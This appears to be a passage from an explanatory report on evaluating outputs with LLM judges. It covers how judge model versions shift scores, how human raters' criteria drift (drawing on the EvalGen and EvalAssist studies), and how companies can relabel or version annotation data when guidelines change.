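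Li's paper is a single-author preprint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites it but doesn't replicate it. Sunkavalli's essay study, another single-author preprint, supports the use of anchors. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays. But Sunkavalli compared the old and new versions once, at a known change, so the study isn't evidence for the e-process or the waiting rule.

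### Changes that the average hides

Li's anchor test checks whether the judge's average score on each criterion has changed, but a judge's scores can change a lot while the average barely moves. Zhang and Yang compared neighbouring versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Across all proposals, the average difference was only 0.11, which could be chance. Yet 39% of the proposals in the top-rated group changed between versions, 35 percentage points more than when the same version rated the proposals twice.

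Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its average also moved, so Li's test could have raised an alarm. The team might then have recalibrated the judge by adding a constant to its scores, but that wouldn't restore distinctions the judge no longer makes. Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls on anchors before adopting a new version, to check first whether the scores have bunched together and then whether the ranking has changed. A company should recalibrate only if neither has happened.

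Recalibration works when the whole scale has shifted. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though any one adjustment could be off by about 13 points. But the examples used as anchors need to resemble current outputs. Zhang and Yang measured a shift between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 of 0.45 standard deviations on their anchors and 0.73 on a larger pool.

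### What frozen labels can't reveal

Stable anchor scores show only that the judge still scores old outputs as it used to. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from current models do poorly on answers from later ones. If a new version of a chatbot writes in a style that people like but the judge underrates, the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't, so Li's rule wrongly attributes the lower scores to the product. If the judge overrates the new style instead, a real decline in the product may set off neither alarm.

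Frozen labels also can't show that people's standards have moved. Li acknowledges this and suggests having people relabel the anchors periodically. Because people are inconsistent, relabelling needs enough ratings to distinguish a real shift from chance. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that they had changed their mind. These results are better evidence of noise than of a shift in standards, despite the paper's title.

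A company therefore needs two more checks. People have to rate a sample of recent outputs, as Netflix's raters do every week, and relabel some of the anchors without seeing the old labels. If only one thing has changed, the combined results should look roughly like this:

| What changed | Judge's scores on anchors | People's new labels on anchors | Recent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Shift | Stay the same | The judge's agreement with people changes |
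| The product got worse | Stay the same | Stay the same | People and the judge both give lower scores |
| Outputs became harder to judge | Stay the same | Stay the same | The judge agrees with people less |
| People's standards | Stay the same | Shift | The judge agrees with people less |

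## When the human standard changes: the EvalGen study

A person's standard can change during a single grading session. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this happen when nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade, a problem the researchers named criteria drift. A judge can then come to agree less with a rater even though its verdicts have stayed the same.

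### Grading while the tool writes the checks

In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, based on the prompt of the system under test. The user can edit or delete these criteria and add others. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, which are either short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. While the checks run, the user grades outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

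It scores the match by combining sensitivity, which the paper calls coverage, with the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that the checks fail:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that works without human help. For a test on 100 product descriptions, a person chose EvalGen's criteria and gave 16 grades. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a medical task the tools tied, each catching only a third of the bad outputs.

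For the user study, the researchers recruited nine people through Twitter who had built products on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, under instructions not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud. Seven began with criteria, and two began by grading five to ten outputs. One of the seven later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

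Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused similar trouble. One participant didn't want Nike listed if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # character and suited only the second. When asked afterwards whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave a median answer of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

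Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad. Consistent labels can therefore hide a change of standard, and a judge's grades may keep matching labels that the rater no longer believes.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, and compare graders to courts, which keep meeting cases that existing rules don't cover. Forty minutes is too short to show that. Most participants were also grading an unfamiliar task that the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may have been ordinary learning that would have slowed within a day. The study had no comparison group that spent the time thinking about the task without grading. It is good evidence that people can't write down all their criteria in advance, but weak evidence about how much a trained rater's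 standard changes over months.

### An unchanged judge that fails its check

Suppose a company has a judge for this task and requires 85% agreement with its rater. In January, the rater accepts an output that lists Nike because of the hashtag "#Nike". By March, she has decided that a hashtag doesn't count as a mention, and she rejects a similar output that lists Adidas because of "#Adidas". Each month's test has 100 outputs, 20 of which contain a name taken from a hashtag. The judge passes 18 of those 20 in both months.

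| Outputs | Agreements in January | Agreements in March |
|---|---|---|
| 80 without hashtag names | 72 | 72 |
| 20 with hashtag names | 18 | 2 |
| All 100 | 90 | 74 |

Agreement has fallen by 16 points and crossed the threshold, although the judge treats both months' outputs in the same way.

Retraining the judge on all the labels, old and new, can leave its verdicts on hashtag names unchanged. Suppose the company has 1,000 labels from before the change and 500 from after it. Of the 300 labels on outputs with hashtag names, 200 are passes and 100 are failures. If the judge has no information about when each label was written, it will learn that such outputs have a 67% chance of passing. If it has to choose between pass and fail, it will pass them all, as it did before. It may also learn to rely on an incidental difference between the two periods, such as the topics people were tweeting about.

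Pooling the test labels hides the problem. The next table assumes that each judge follows one standard perfectly and that the test set has the same mixture of old and new labels.

| Standard the judge follows | Agreement with old labels | Agreement with new labels | Agreement with pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| New | 80% | 100% | 87% |

A threshold of 90% on the pooled labels would pass the outdated judge and reject the one that does what the company now wants. Meta could safely keep its old batches of ratings for chat characters only because its annotators' guidelines had hardly changed.

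### Later tests of tools like EvalGen

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, studied how 15 IBM employees refined criteria with a tool called EvalAssist. Each person did six tasks, judging summaries, answers from a human-resources chatbot and invitations to an office party. They scored outputs separately in three tasks and compared them in pairs in the other three. They could change the criteria and rerun the judge until they were satisfied.

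The 15 people ran the judge 131 times, or about one and a half times per task, so many of them can't have revised their criteria much. When they scored outputs separately, the most common refinement (37%) was to make a definition more specific, and the next most common (18%) was to switch to another judge model. Some criteria became so specific that they fit the article on the screen but would have failed on others. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 700 users inside IBM, also describes people who left terms so vague that the judge had to decide what they meant. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which builds on the idea of criteria drift, argues that to write rules that cover every case, people need to compare outputs with different scores as well as discover criteria.

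Some of the 15 participants changed their expected result after reading the judge's explanation. One said the judge had been more accurate than they were. The study doesn't report how often this happened or how often the change was an improvement. Either way, the judge's measured agreement goes up even though the judge hasn't changed, which is the reverse of the hashtag example. This is another reason to record people's verdicts before showing them the judge's, as Meta does with its first reviewers.

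*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference, takes up the idea that criteria and examples should develop together. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, one of whom could get human reviews only about once a month and relied on gut feeling in between. The researchers then built a tool for writing instructions for a model that moderates comments. When the model makes a mistake, the user explains what was wrong and labels three similar comments. The tool then suggests new instructions and tests them on every saved example.

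Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, spent up to ten minutes with this tool and up to ten with a plain editor. They then labelled 20 real comments. The model's verdicts matched their labels better with the new tool, where the average F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.56 with the editor (p = 0.024). Test sets made with the new tool were also larger, averaging 14.2 examples compared with 7.9, and 52% of their examples had exposed a mistake, compared with 27%.

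The plain editor lacked both the suggested instructions and the generated examples, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also didn't test what happens when a user's policy changes. The tool keeps every label and shows the user's past labels to an LLM judge as examples, so a label from an abandoned policy would keep influencing the judge. Lee and Kahng acknowledge that their tool doesn't fully resolve conflicts between policies. Participants also disliked having to call borderline comments simply right or wrong, and they could easily make such forced choices differently on another day.

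### A new standard or a tired rater?

Before changing a judge to match a rater's new verdicts, a company needs to know whether the rater's standards have really changed, which can be difficult to determine. When Zhang and colleagues had participants rate the same research idea twice, the ratings were too noisy to establish a shift in standards. The importance participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities didn't change detectably either.

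The same study tuned an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the researchers got a difference of −0.16 and concluded that the gain had disappeared. However, the 95% confidence interval, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29. With only one repeated idea per person, the adjustment was too noisy to show whether the gain had disappeared. The researchers also couldn't separate a change of view from growing familiarity with the form or from the effect of reading AI-generated ideas in between.

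A better study would slip many old outputs back into the rater's normal work, without their old labels. Some would return later the same day and others a month later, at random points in a session. Suppose the rater reverses 10% of her passes on the same day, which measures her ordinary inconsistency. A month later, she reverses 11% of her passes on outputs without hashtag names and 70% on outputs with them. Carelessness wouldn't single out hashtags, so she has probably changed her standard. If she were tired, reversals would become more common towards the end of each session and many would disappear when she graded the same outputs fresh the next morning. (EvalGen's grading screen had a button marked "I'm Tired", but the study didn't measure fatigue.)

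The rater should also be able to state her new rule and apply it to outputs she hasn't seen. Even then, the rule may be bad. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Someone responsible for the product has to decide which standard to adopt. To find out whether grading itself causes the change, researchers could randomly assign some raters to grade 50 new outputs between the two tests and the others to do unrelated work.

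### What to do with the old labels

After a company adopts a new standard, the most thorough remedy is to relabel the existing data. The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) tells project managers to correct all earlier annotations after a late change to the guidelines. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes clarifications, which leave existing labels valid, from changes that contradict them. All stakeholders should approve these contradictory changes, because they require reviewing or discarding past work. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) describes one practitioner's team that lost a lot of data after a change of procedure because it could not convert the old labels.

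Relabelling a dataset doesn't always produce final labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition. The team expected to fix its guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them as new edge cases appeared. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time. Because these images were contested, that figure is weak evidence about the other labels. Annotators who knew the model's answer may also have deferred to it.

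Relabelling takes less work when each label is stored with the version of the guidelines it followed. In the hashtag example, the company would need to recheck only the 200 old labels on outputs with hashtag names and could keep the other 800. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further and has annotators record the specific guideline behind each label, which its authors think could limit the cost of later changes. It also warns against training a model on datasets that share the same categories but have incompatible guidelines. An annotation specialist interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of data for self-driving cars, wanted versioning "so we know which batch followed which version of the rules". This advice is sensible, but it rests more on practitioners' experience than on experiments.

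Companies should also keep the old labels when they add new ones. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms, changed several rules during annotation. At first, for instance, its annotators didn't label "brain" as a part of the body. The final training labels follow one consistent set of rules, but *PrionNER* didn't keep the two annotators' separate versions, so it couldn't formally compare them.

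A third option is to keep conflicting labels as information about how people differ. This works for the two EvalGen participants who disagreed about Nike, since neither was wrong, and a judge could report that people disagree about such outputs. It doesn't work for a rater who has abandoned her January standard, because her old labels no longer represent anyone's opinion. A company also can't remove real disagreement by having a language model clarify the rubric's wording. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people.

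Rewriting the rubric may not change the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria but left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. A company that changes its guidelines should therefore test the re-tuned judge separately on outputs for which the old and new rules require different verdicts.
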